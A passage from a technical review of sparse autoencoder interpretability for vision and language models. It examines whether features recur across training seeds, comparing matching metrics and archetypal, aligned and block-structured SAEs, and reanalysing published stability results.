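The local penalty discourages adjacent patches from sharing a feature, so it doesn't suit every small object either. Mencattini and colleagues give a thin pole in front of a wall as an example of something for the local part to explain, but a pole covers a line of adjacent patches. Suppose it covers the row of four patches from the earlier example. One local feature that fires on all four has a penalty of 13.7, while two features with the same direction that alternate along the pole have a total penalty of 7.7. The penalty can therefore encourage the fragmentation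 that Spatial-SAE is meant to prevent.

The encoder also makes feature maps harder to interpret. Most active features in the TopK version are smooth, and their encoder never receives the patch's own activation. If a football lies on a lawn, the surrounding patches may cause the grass feature to fire on the ball as well. A map without holes then shows where the surroundings suggest grass, which can include patches that contain none.

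Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the neighbour-based encoder. Mencattini and colleagues also tested a simpler encoder that computes the smooth code from the patch itself. With that encoder, adding the spatial penalty raised normalized F1 by a median of 6.5 points, and switching to the neighbour-based encoder added only about 2 more. The simpler encoder looks like the better choice for most interpretation work, because its maps still reflect each patch directly. The result also makes it unlikely that Spatial-SAE's advantage comes only from a more powerful encoder.

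### Does the gain carry over?

Mencattini and colleagues chose the penalty strength, the encoder and the split between smooth and local features partly by their normalized F1 on ADE20K, which could favour Spatial-SAE on that dataset. They then retrained with the same choices on COCO-Stuff, another fully labelled dataset. Normalized F1 improved by 1.4 to 7.1 points and region coherence by 6.5 to 9.0, depending on the sparsity method. The average rating for consistent meaning rose by 0.14 to 0.73 on a ten-point scale. The gains are not specific to ADE20K, but all these tests use the same layer of the same DINOv2 model.

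The main scores are averages over five seeds and are fairly repeatable, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points for TopK's 65.4. Mencattini and colleagues don't report whether the five runs learned the same atoms. Two runs could reach the same score with different dictionaries, so more coherent maps don't show that the features are more stable.

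## Do two training runs find the same features?

To check whether two runs learned the same atoms, researchers first have to match the atoms across runs, because an SAE's atoms come in no particular order. The atom for fur might be number 12 in one run and number 2,907 in another. Researchers compare atoms by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two atoms that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

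### Two ways to pair atoms

The stricter method gives every atom in the first dictionary its own partner in the second, and chooses the pairing with the highest average similarity. For dictionaries of $m$ atoms $d_i$ and $d'_j$, the score is

$$S = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. The looser method compares each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several atoms share the same neighbour:

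$$N = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\ \cos\big(d_i, d'_j\big).$$

$N$ is never lower than $S$. Some papers report the distances $1-S$ or $1-N$ instead, so that lower values mean better agreement.

Suppose the first run has two atoms, both for fur, and the second has one for fur and one for sky. Each atom in the first run has a similarity of 0.9 to the second run's fur atom and 0.1 to its sky atom. The nearest-neighbour score is 0.9 when averaged over the first run's atoms, but 0.5 when averaged over the second's. One-to-one matching has to pair one of the fur atoms with the sky atom, so its score is 0.5.

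In practice the two scores are usually close. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) computed both for SAEs of language models and found that, for most atoms, the assigned partner was also the nearest neighbour.

### What an average of 0.5 can mean

Two runs can have an average similarity of 0.5 for different reasons. In a dictionary of ten atoms, five might recur exactly in the second run while the other five resemble nothing there. Half the dictionary is then reproducible, and comparing the runs shows which half. Alternatively, all ten might recur loosely, each at an angle of 60 degrees to its partner, in which case no atom is reproducible.

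To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the individual similarities. Paulo and Belrose did this for two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They matched the features twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions. The similarities formed a high group and a low group. The average similarity was 0.72 for features that had the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest. This result is closer to the first case than to the second, but even the good matches are often inexact.

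In this test, a feature counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their features, and the figure for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B was 30%. The 0.7 threshold is a convention, and it allows matched vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the share of features above 0.7 and the stricter count, which together are more informative than any one of them.

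### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two unrelated dictionaries also score above zero, because each atom is matched with the most similar of thousands of atoms in the other dictionary. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, but the closest of 3,840 random directions to a given direction has a similarity of about 0.13 on average. This chance level is higher in spaces with fewer dimensions.

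Liu measured agreement against this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. TopK SAEs trained on the 128-dimensional activations of a small arithmetic transformer reached a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.73. That is 2.44 times the chance level, so chance was about 0.30. SAEs trained on a larger language model, Pythia-410M, reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

These multiples are hard to compare. With a chance level of 0.30, even two identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance, so the arithmetic model could never have matched Pythia-410M's multiple. A better measure is the fraction of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that a score covers. For a score $s$ and a chance level $b$, this is $(s-b)/(1-b)$, or about 0.61 for the arithmetic model.

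Liu also found that when the SAE replaced its unused atoms with new ones, agreement jumped to 0.888 by epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without replacement. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have wrongly suggested that replacement fixes instability.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) report the main measurements for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained each type of SAE four times, changing only the random seed, and computed the one-to-one score. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored about 0.5. The pattern was similar when they altered 5% or 10% of the training data.

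*Archetypal SAEs* (2025), a blog post about the work, takes such scores to mean that retraining replaces almost half of the concepts. That would be the first of the two ten-atom cases, but the average can't show which case applies. The reported similarity of the single best pair was 0.993 for TopK, which shows only that at least one atom recurs almost exactly.

Their definition also lets two atoms match if they point in opposite directions. This is questionable for SAEs, because their activations are never negative. For example, DINOv2's opposing atoms for white shirts and black shirts could count as the same feature.

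Fel and colleagues suspected that ordinary SAEs are unstable because their atoms can point anywhere, including far from any real activation, where the random start has more influence. An archetypal SAE builds its atoms out of real activations instead:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \qquad \lVert\Lambda_i\rVert \le \delta.$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 centroids, which the k-means algorithm produces by grouping the activations into clusters and averaging each one. The centroids stay fixed during training. Each atom is a weighted average of centroids, with its weights in one row of $W$, so an atom might be 70% one centroid and 30% another. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the centroids. The relaxed version also learns a small correction $\Lambda$, which lets each atom move up to a distance $\delta$ outside the hull.

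The table shows their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its atoms from averages of the data.

| Method | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3 |

The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of the older method with the reconstruction quality of a TopK SAE. However, these codes were only 90% sparse, with about 200 active features per token. The scores may not carry over to SAEs with 8 or 16 active features, since Paulo and Belrose found that fewer active features increase agreement.

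Fel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ. If $A$ and $A'$ are the two sets of training activations and differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lVert D - D'\rVert_F \le \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min\big(\lVert A\rVert_F, \lVert A'\rVert_F\big).$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This limit is too loose to explain the results. Any two dictionaries of $m$ unit-length atoms differ by at most $2\sqrt{m}$, and $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is far greater than 1 for millions of activations. Ordinary SAEs with unit-length atoms therefore satisfy the limit too, so the evidence for archetypal SAEs comes from the measured scores.

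### The shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung found a problem with those scores. In the archetypal SAE, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ starts at zero, so every atom starts exactly on a centroid. All runs use the same centroids, so their dictionaries are identical before training. Only the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data differ. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random atoms in each run.

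To separate the effects of the constraint and the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung used Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, which trains SAEs on DINOv2 patch tokens from photographs of rabbits. They measured the one-to-one distance between two runs, so a lower distance means greater stability.

| SAE | Starting atoms | Distance between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | random, different in each run | 0.433 | 0.573 |
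| Archetypal | shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Plain TopK | shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 |

A plain SAE with the shared start was much more stable than the archetypal SAE. Switching off the archetypal SAE's constraint gave exactly the same numbers as in the last row, because this makes it a plain SAE that starts from the centroids. On Pythia-160M, the three distances were 0.200, 0.170 and 0.112, in the same order as in the table.

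So the shared start is enough to produce high agreement, and the constraint reduced that agreement. This doesn't make the plain SAE with shared centroids a better source of real concepts, since an SAE that never moved its atoms would have a distance of zero. A shared start is useful in practice because other researchers who begin with the same centroids will get roughly the same dictionary and can reuse its labels. But showing stabilization requires different starting points.

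Brzozowski and Chung tested for stabilization on Pythia-160M by training SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens and measuring the nearest-neighbour distance between them. Two plain TopK SAEs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart. Two archetypal SAEs with random starts began about 0.88 apart, roughly as far as random directions would be, and ended about 0.35 apart, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence. The archetypal SAEs with the shared start stayed at a distance of zero throughout training.

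That last result is surprising given the distance of 0.170 for archetypal SAEs in the other Pythia experiment. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, and these differences may affect how similar runs with a shared starting point remain after training.

The random start may also have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. An average of many randomly chosen centroids lies close to the overall mean, so depending on how Brzozowski and Chung drew the weights, the atoms could all have started near that mean. A fairer test would run k-means separately for each SAE, with different images and seeds, and start the atoms at the resulting centroids.

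The evidence is thinner for images than for language. Brzozowski and Chung used a single class of photographs and the notebook's settings, and their SAEs reproduced only about 57% of the variance, compared with 89% in the original experiments. They tracked distances during training only on the language model, and they never trained archetypal SAEs on images from different starting points. Their results show that the published scores are not evidence that the archetypal constraint helps, but it could still help on a full image dataset. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

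*Into the Rabbit Hull* also used an archetypal SAE, so there is no good evidence yet that its Elsewhere features, or its features for the left and right of the frame, would reappear in a training run with a different initialization.

Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for language models, also all started from the same random seed. Another group had matched features between adjacent layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

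### How a shared offset distorts cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two atoms as seen from the origin. If the activations have a large average, atoms built from them inherit it and look alike whatever else they contain. Suppose two atoms share a component of length 2 and each also has its own component of length 3, with all three components at right angles to each other. The atoms' cosine similarity is $4/(4+9) \approx 0.31$. Subtracting the shared component reduces it to 0.

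Brzozowski and Chung found an offset of about this size in DINOv2. The average similarity between centroids was 0.298 before they subtracted the mean activation and about 0 afterwards. In Pythia-160M it fell from 0.362 to 0.002. Without this correction, called centring, the comparison favours archetypal SAEs, because their atoms are averages of centroids and so include the mean, while a plain SAE can represent the mean with its decoder offset $b$ and leave it out of the atoms.

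The distortion mostly affects poor matches. In the example, the shared component would raise a similarity of 0.5 between the atoms' own components to 0.65, but would add nothing if those components were identical. Centring would lower an uncentred score of 0.927 on DINOv2 only to about 0.90, assuming the atoms carry the same offset as the centroids. The offset alone therefore can't account for the high archetypal score.

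It isn't clear whether that score was computed on centred activations. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would remove the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library, though the published figures could have come from other code. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in all the experiments in the table above, so the offset doesn't explain the differences between those distances.

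### Are TopK SAEs more or less stable?

In the DINOv2 results, SAEs with an L1 penalty were clearly more stable than TopK SAEs. Studies of language models disagree. Paulo and Belrose found the same ordering as in DINOv2, even when they controlled for sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Of the seven types of SAE they compared on Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest agreement, with about 0.80 for TopK.

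Different sources of randomness can't explain the conflict. Paulo and Belrose varied the SAEs' starting weights and gave every run the same data in the same order. Song and colleagues did the same, according to Brzozowski and Chung, who checked the released code. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also varies only the starting weights. Agreement could have been lower in all three studies if the runs had also seen different data.

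Song and colleagues report the average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of features that pass a strict test. Many features could fail such a test even when the average is 0.80. But about 83% of the matched TopK pairs in Song and colleagues' experiment had a similarity above 0.58, so their SAEs probably agreed better than the SAEs in which Paulo and Belrose found 42% shared features.

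The choice of settings is a more likely cause. Paulo and Belrose compared SAE types on GPT-2. Song and colleagues used a different model and, for each type, chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Choosing settings this way shows how much agreement each type can reach, but it may favour SAEs that reconstruct poorly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, TopK SAEs with fewer active features were more stable but explained less of the variance. Song and colleagues saw no strong tradeoff of this kind in their experiments.

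Unused features could also reverse the ranking. Brzozowski and Chung mention that this came up in the public review of Paulo and Belrose's paper. A feature that never fires gets little or no training, so its atom may stay close to its random start and match nothing. If the working features have an average similarity of 0.85, and 20% of the dictionary is unused with an average similarity of 0.13, counting the unused features lowers the overall average to 0.71. Song and colleagues found that the standard SAE had many rarely active features that lowered its average.

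This can't explain the DINOv2 results, because Fel and colleagues report no unused features for either type. The L1 SAE reconstructed less well, with an $R^2$ of 83.9% against 89.5% for TopK, so part of its advantage may come from a simpler code. For image models, the evidence favours L1 over TopK, but it comes from one study, and a comparison at equal reconstruction could change the result.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect stable TopK SAEs. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same data perfectly with exactly $k$ active features per example, and each has only one such code for every activation, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their atoms. The theorem requires a particular set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, which is about $6 \times 10^{63}$ for 32,000 atoms and eight active features, and real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly. Song and colleagues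 treat high agreement on real activations as an empirical finding, not as a consequence of the theorem.

Their experiments with artificial data also show that two runs can learn different atoms even when both recover the true features well. When an SAE had 160 atoms for 80 true features, its atoms matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare atoms mean that each run can represent the same features differently.

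Short training also lowers agreement, even when reconstruction seems to have leveled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million. The share of features that passed a strict matching test rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction with the smaller samples was already close to the full-data level. Liu found that reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

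Too little data is unlikely to be the main reason for the low TopK score on DINOv2. Fel and colleagues trained for 50 epochs of about 250 million tokens each, or 12.5 billion in total. Too little data is a more plausible explanation in the rabbit experiment, which used much less data and ran for only 20 epochs.

### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a remedy that changes the encoder instead of the atoms. In ordinary SAEs, the inner product $e_i \cdot d_i$ between a feature's encoder direction and its atom tends to be close to either 1 or 0. Features with an inner product near 1 were more likely to reappear in another SAE, and the inner product had a correlation of 0.65 with the similarity of the best match.

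A value of 1 means that the encoder, given the atom itself as input, assigns it a strength of 1 before adding its offset. In an SAE with one feature and no offsets, perfect reconstruction requires exactly this. Aligned training enforces it for every feature by computing the encoder direction from a freely learned vector $a_i$:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i.$$

For example, if the atom is $(1, 0)$ and the free vector is $(0.4, 0.5)$, the encoder direction becomes $(1, 0.5)$. The formula changes only the free vector's component along the atom, and it adds no settings to tune.

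Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. It improved reconstruction in most settings and left almost no unused features. They show the effect on stability for Gemma, using dictionaries of about 65,000 atoms. Separate runs of the aligned SAEs agreed more than runs of ordinary ones throughout training, and the difference appeared early. Unlike the archetypal result, this one doesn't require the runs to start from the same atoms.

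Their explanation for the gain, that the constraint stops the encoder and the atom from rotating independently, is less convincing. An encoder direction in Gemma has 2,304 numbers, and the constraint removes only one degree of freedom, so the encoder can still point in almost any direction. Part of the gain may come from having fewer unused features. Comparing only the features that fire in both kinds of SAE would show how much of the gain this accounts for.

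They did not test aligned training on an image model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes vision data in its tests of another remedy, which lets features take negative values and adds a regularization term to the loss. It also reports that stability depends heavily on the training recipe, so comparisons between methods need to keep the rest of the recipe the same.

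## Which features recur across runs, and why do others not?

An average agreement score doesn't show which features would recur in a second training run. Firing rate is one possible predictor. Rare features get few updates during training, so their atoms may stay close to their random start, as those of unused features do. Rare features also contribute little to the loss, so the loss only weakly determines which version of them is learned.

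### Strong, common features recur

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five BatchTopK SAEs from different seeds, each with 4,096 atoms. They used embeddings from SigLIP2, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Each image or caption has a single vector, so these features have no activation maps. With one-to-one matching, the average similarity between two runs was only 0.16.

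Papadimitriou and colleagues then ranked the features by energy, which is a feature's average activation over the whole data set, zeros included. The top 512 features held about 99% of the total energy. When they matched only the top 512 features from each run, the similarity rose to 0.92. They conclude that SAEs reliably find a core of heavily used features and that the instability comes from features that are hardly used.

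The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The second half is less clear, because many of the other 3,584 atoms may not represent anything. The best pairing of the full dictionaries can't score lower than pairing the top 512 and the rest separately. Since the average is 0.16 over all atoms and 0.92 over the top 512, the rest can average at most 0.05. Random unit-length directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions would score roughly 0.1. Some of these atoms may be shorter than unit length, which the training allowed, or many unused atoms may point the same way. In either case, the low score wouldn't mean that thousands of rare concepts had changed from run to run.

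The score of 0.92 may also be somewhat too high. SigLIP2 places images and captions in separate regions, so atoms for the same kind of input may share an offset like the one in DINOv2. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that features that perfectly separate images from captions tend to have very high energy, so part of the stable core may represent the difference between images and text.

A feature's energy depends on both its firing rate and how strongly it fires. A feature that fires on 10% of inputs with strength 0.1 has the same energy as one that fires on 1% with strength 1. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes a trade-off between firing rate and strength in DINOv2, with positional features, which fire often but weakly, at one end. Hugo Fry's 2024 SAE for CLIP, one of the first for a vision transformer, had a separate cluster of features that fired very rarely. To find out whether rarity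 or weakness makes features unstable, one would have to compare features with the same energy but different firing rates.

### What unstable features look like in a language model

The most detailed comparison of stable and unstable features uses text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each, trained on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. For each feature in one run, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 runs had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of those runs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. Most features had matches in nearly all the other runs or in very few, as in the ten-atom example where half the dictionary recurs.

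| | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Average firing rate, per token | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Explanations that mention "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Explanations that mention "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| Effective rank, as a share of all dimensions | 0.59–0.65 | 0.80–0.81 |

On average, stable features fire only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, and the two groups differ more noticeably in content. Automatic explanations of unstable features mostly mention fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable features more often mention phrases and grammatical roles. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy. The closest visual counterpart to a word fragment might be a local texture or a corner at a particular place in a patch, but nobody has shown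 that such features are less stable in image models.

Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their lower firing rate, still did much less damage to both.

More training removes some, but not all, of the instability. The share of unstable features fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%. If too few updates were the only cause, the share should have kept falling.

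The researchers also pooled atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the atoms that had recurred most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Anyone who can train several SAEs on an image model could build a dictionary of mostly recurring features the same way. Tuning made some atoms less reproducible, which suggests unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

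### The same subspace with different atoms

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues that an unstable atom is one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of the activation space, rather than noise. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable atoms from their directions did almost as well on the atoms of other runs. The leading directions among one run's unstable atoms also accounted for another run's unstable atoms nearly as well as that run's own leading directions did. The unstable atoms therefore occupy a similar region in every run, even though individual atoms don't recur.

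But this region is large. The unstable features use about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations, as estimated by their effective rank. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Part of the gap in effective rank between the stable and unstable features may also come from group size, since there are about five times as many stable features and a smaller set of random vectors tends to have a lower effective rank. The classifier is better evidence for a shared region than the ranks are.

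An artificial example shows that the mechanism can work. The researchers created 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. They then trained SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run. Atoms for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although different runs found similar subspaces for them.

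### How two runs can divide up a circle

SAEs often split a continuous concept, such as the angle of a curve or the direction of light, among atoms that each cover part of its range. Bhalla and colleagues call this "tiling" and suggest that it makes features unstable across runs, because many different tilings can represent the same concept equally well.

Suppose a concept's activations form a circle in a plane. One run places eight atoms around the circle, 45 degrees apart, and another run places eight atoms rotated by half a step. Each atom is then 22.5 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other run, and their cosine similarity is $\cos 22.5° \approx 0.92$. With four atoms per run, half a step is 45 degrees and the similarity is 0.71. In both cases, the two dictionaries span the same plane.

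An offset of half a step is the worst case for evenly spaced atoms. If the offset is random, the average similarity is about 0.97 with eight atoms and 0.90 with four. A flat circle therefore can't explain the low scores that image SAEs often get. It can't explain the 25% in the artificial example either, since any atom in the plane would pass the 0.7 threshold if the other run had an atom at least every 90 degrees. Some of those SAEs must have covered the plane unevenly or mixed in directions from outside it.

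Concepts with more dimensions allow much worse matches between runs. In three dimensions, four atoms pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron can build any vector using non-negative activations. Another run could use the opposite four directions. Every atom would have a similarity of only 0.33 to its closest match in the other run, although both runs describe the same space perfectly.

### Are visual concepts really continuous?

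The best evidence from image models comes from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replace single atoms with blocks of several atoms that switch on and off together:

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g.$$

$S$ is the set of active blocks. In the main version, $D_g$ contains $b$ perpendicular atoms of length one, and $z_g$ contains $b$ numbers, which can be negative. The model keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\lVert z_g\rVert$. The norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position of $z_g$ within the block indicates which variety it is, such as a curve at 30 degrees.

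They also explain why an ordinary SAE tends to tile instead. The SAE can activate only a limited number of atoms at once, and fully representing a three-dimensional concept uses three of them. If each atom covers a small part of the concept's range, only one has to be active at a time, but the SAE needs more atoms in total and reconstructs the concept less exactly.

Fel and colleagues examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of curve angles, but a single 16-dimensional block responded at every angle. As a synthetic curve rotated through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed loop. A simple circle, which repeats once per turn, accounted for only 59% of the loop's variance. Components that repeat two, three and four times per turn accounted for another 18%, 12% and 7%.

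These extra components make a large difference to agreement between runs. If $w_j$ is the share of variance in the component that repeats $j$ times, the average similarity between the outputs for two curves $\delta$ degrees apart is

$$\sum_j w_j \cos(j\delta).$$

Suppose each atom points towards the output for one angle, and the atoms in two runs are offset by half the angle between neighbouring atoms. With eight atoms per run, the similarity is about 0.72, compared with 0.92 for the flat circle. With four atoms, it is about 0.26, compared with 0.71. So a real visual concept could produce scores that usually count as disagreement between runs. These figures are calculated from the measured loop, and confirming them would require comparing SAEs trained on InceptionV1 from different seeds.

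DINOv3 also has continuous concepts. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around them. One block's norm followed the amount of light reaching the object, regardless of which object it was, and another block followed the amount of shadow. They selected these two blocks because the blocks varied with the lighting, so the result shows that such concepts exist but not how common they are.

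Fel and colleagues estimate that the average concept in DINOv3 has two to four dimensions, because the average stable rank levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 dimensions. This estimate depends on the measure, since stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. Effective rank gives them more weight, and by that measure 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three versions used about ten dimensions. It is safer to conclude that many concepts use more than one dimension than that they typically use three.

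On artificial data made from sums of lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of its matching shape, while a single TopK atom recovered 53%. The gap is partly due to how the score works, because one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle. An SAE would therefore score badly even if its atoms tiled every shape perfectly.

### Do SAEs find the whole concept as a group?

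Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a continuous concept. In capture, a small fixed group of features fires for every value of the concept. In shattering, different features cover separate parts of the range. In dilution, which lies between the two, many overlapping features represent the concept without forming a compact group. On artificial data with known shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when the number of active features was about equal to the number of shapes in each example. With more active features, the representation became diluted.

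SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B also showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues examined concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, and found that reconstructing each one took many more SAE features than it had dimensions. Individual features responded to limited ranges, such as a particular decade or the last digit of a year.

Researchers should therefore compare groups of atoms across runs as well as single atoms, but they first have to find the groups. Grouping atoms by similar direction is unreliable, because a group can form a circle, and atoms on opposite sides of it point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues got better results by grouping features according to which ones fire together and which rarely do. They tested this on only three concepts, with three features for each, so the method needs a larger test.

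Blocks would make the comparison easier. Rotating the atoms within a block and adjusting their activations leaves the output unchanged, so the individual atoms have no meaning of their own, and only the subspace matters. For two blocks with $b$ perpendicular atoms each, one can measure agreement as

$$\frac1b\lVert D_g D_h'^{\top}\rVert_F^2.$$

Blocks from two runs can be compared by the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces. This overlap is 1 if the blocks span the same subspace, and about 0.004 for random three-dimensional blocks in a 768-dimensional space. Suppose one run describes a plane with atoms at 0 and 90 degrees, and another describes the same plane with atoms at 45 and 135 degrees. The best cosine similarity between atoms from the two runs is only 0.71, but the blocks have an overlap of 1 because they span the same plane. Training block featurizers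 on DINOv3 from several seeds and comparing their blocks this way would directly test whether concepts recur when atoms don't.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Under some conditions, every successful run must find the same atoms. In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved a uniqueness theorem much like the one Song and colleagues apply to TopK SAEs. It requires exact reconstruction, only one sparse code for each data point, and enough examples of every combination of atoms that can be active together. The theorem is about perfect solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

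SAEs trained on real activations probably meet none of these requirements. They don't reconstruct exactly, and continuous concepts can have more than one sparse code. On the circle with eight atoms, a data point at 20 degrees is a weighted sum of the atoms at 0 and 45 degrees, but also of the atoms at 0 and 90 degrees. Both codes use two atoms with positive activations, so the data point alone doesn't determine which one an SAE uses.

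Some combinations of rare features also have too few examples. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 4,000, they fire together on about one token in 16 million. The 1.4 million images in *Into the Rabbit Hull* contain about 365 million tokens, so that pair would occur about 23 times. Any particular three such features would probably never fire together. This may be one reason rare features are less stable even when each represents a real concept, although a dictionary can be unique with fewer examples than the theorem requires.

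Bhalla and colleagues prove a result about groups of atoms under weaker assumptions. Suppose $k$ atoms span the $k$-dimensional subspace containing a concept, and reconstruction is good. If no two atoms in the dictionary overlap by more than $1/(2k-1)$, an ideal encoder represents the concept almost entirely with those $k$ atoms. For a three-dimensional concept, the limit is 0.2. DINOv2's opposing shirt atoms exceed the limit, as do neighbouring atoms on the eight-atom circle, which overlap by 0.71. The proof also assumes a step-by-step search for the best atoms, and an SAE's single-pass encoder may select different ones.

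### Can activation maps agree when atoms don't?

When reading a heatmap, whether a feature fires in the same places across runs matters more than whether its atom has the same direction. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) compared both in *PHYSSAE*, using small networks that solve physics equations. These networks take position and time as input, so each feature has an activation map over space and time. For each network, they trained three 512-atom SAEs on the 128-unit last hidden layer.

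Atoms from different runs were barely more similar than chance. With one-to-one matching, their average similarity was 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for random dictionaries. The maps agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 between a feature's map and the most similar map in another run.

Patil and colleagues attribute this to the low dimension of the activations, which have an effective rank of only 2.7 to 5.5. An atom's component outside those few dimensions barely affects what the feature responds to, so it can stay close to its random initial value. Comparing the atoms after projecting them onto the dimensions that the activations use would show how much of the disagreement comes from this leftover randomness.

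The map correlations also need a baseline, because each map was compared with its best match among 512 candidates, whereas the atoms were matched one to one. Smooth maps in a few dimensions are also likely to resemble one another by chance. When Patil and colleagues compared only the features that best matched a known physical quantity, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.81. Matching maps between networks trained on different equations would show how much agreement arises by chance. DINOv2's activations vary in many more dimensions, so its atoms can differ less without changing the maps.

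Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared different types of SAEs in Llama. The SAEs' atoms aligned weakly, and their activations on random text aligned only slightly better. The activations aligned strongly on inputs chosen to vary a single continuous concept. Different SAEs therefore seem to encode the same concept with different features. But the study compared whole sets of features, so it doesn't show that each feature has a counterpart that fires on the same inputs.

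On the circle, atoms from two runs can also be similar while their maps differ. Suppose only the nearest of eight atoms fires at each angle. If the two runs are offset by half a step, an atom and its neighbour in the other run have a similarity of 0.92 but fire together on only half of their ranges. Using more atoms raises the similarity but doesn't change this overlap. On a photograph with many curves, each atom's map would miss half of the patches in its neighbour's map.

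### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

The most direct test on image models is to check whether removing a feature changes the model in the same way as removing its match from another run. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for DINOv2 and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, which varied the model, layer and dictionary size. To remove a feature, Li subtracted its contribution from every token and ran the remaining layers on the result.

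If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output from removing the first feature, and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

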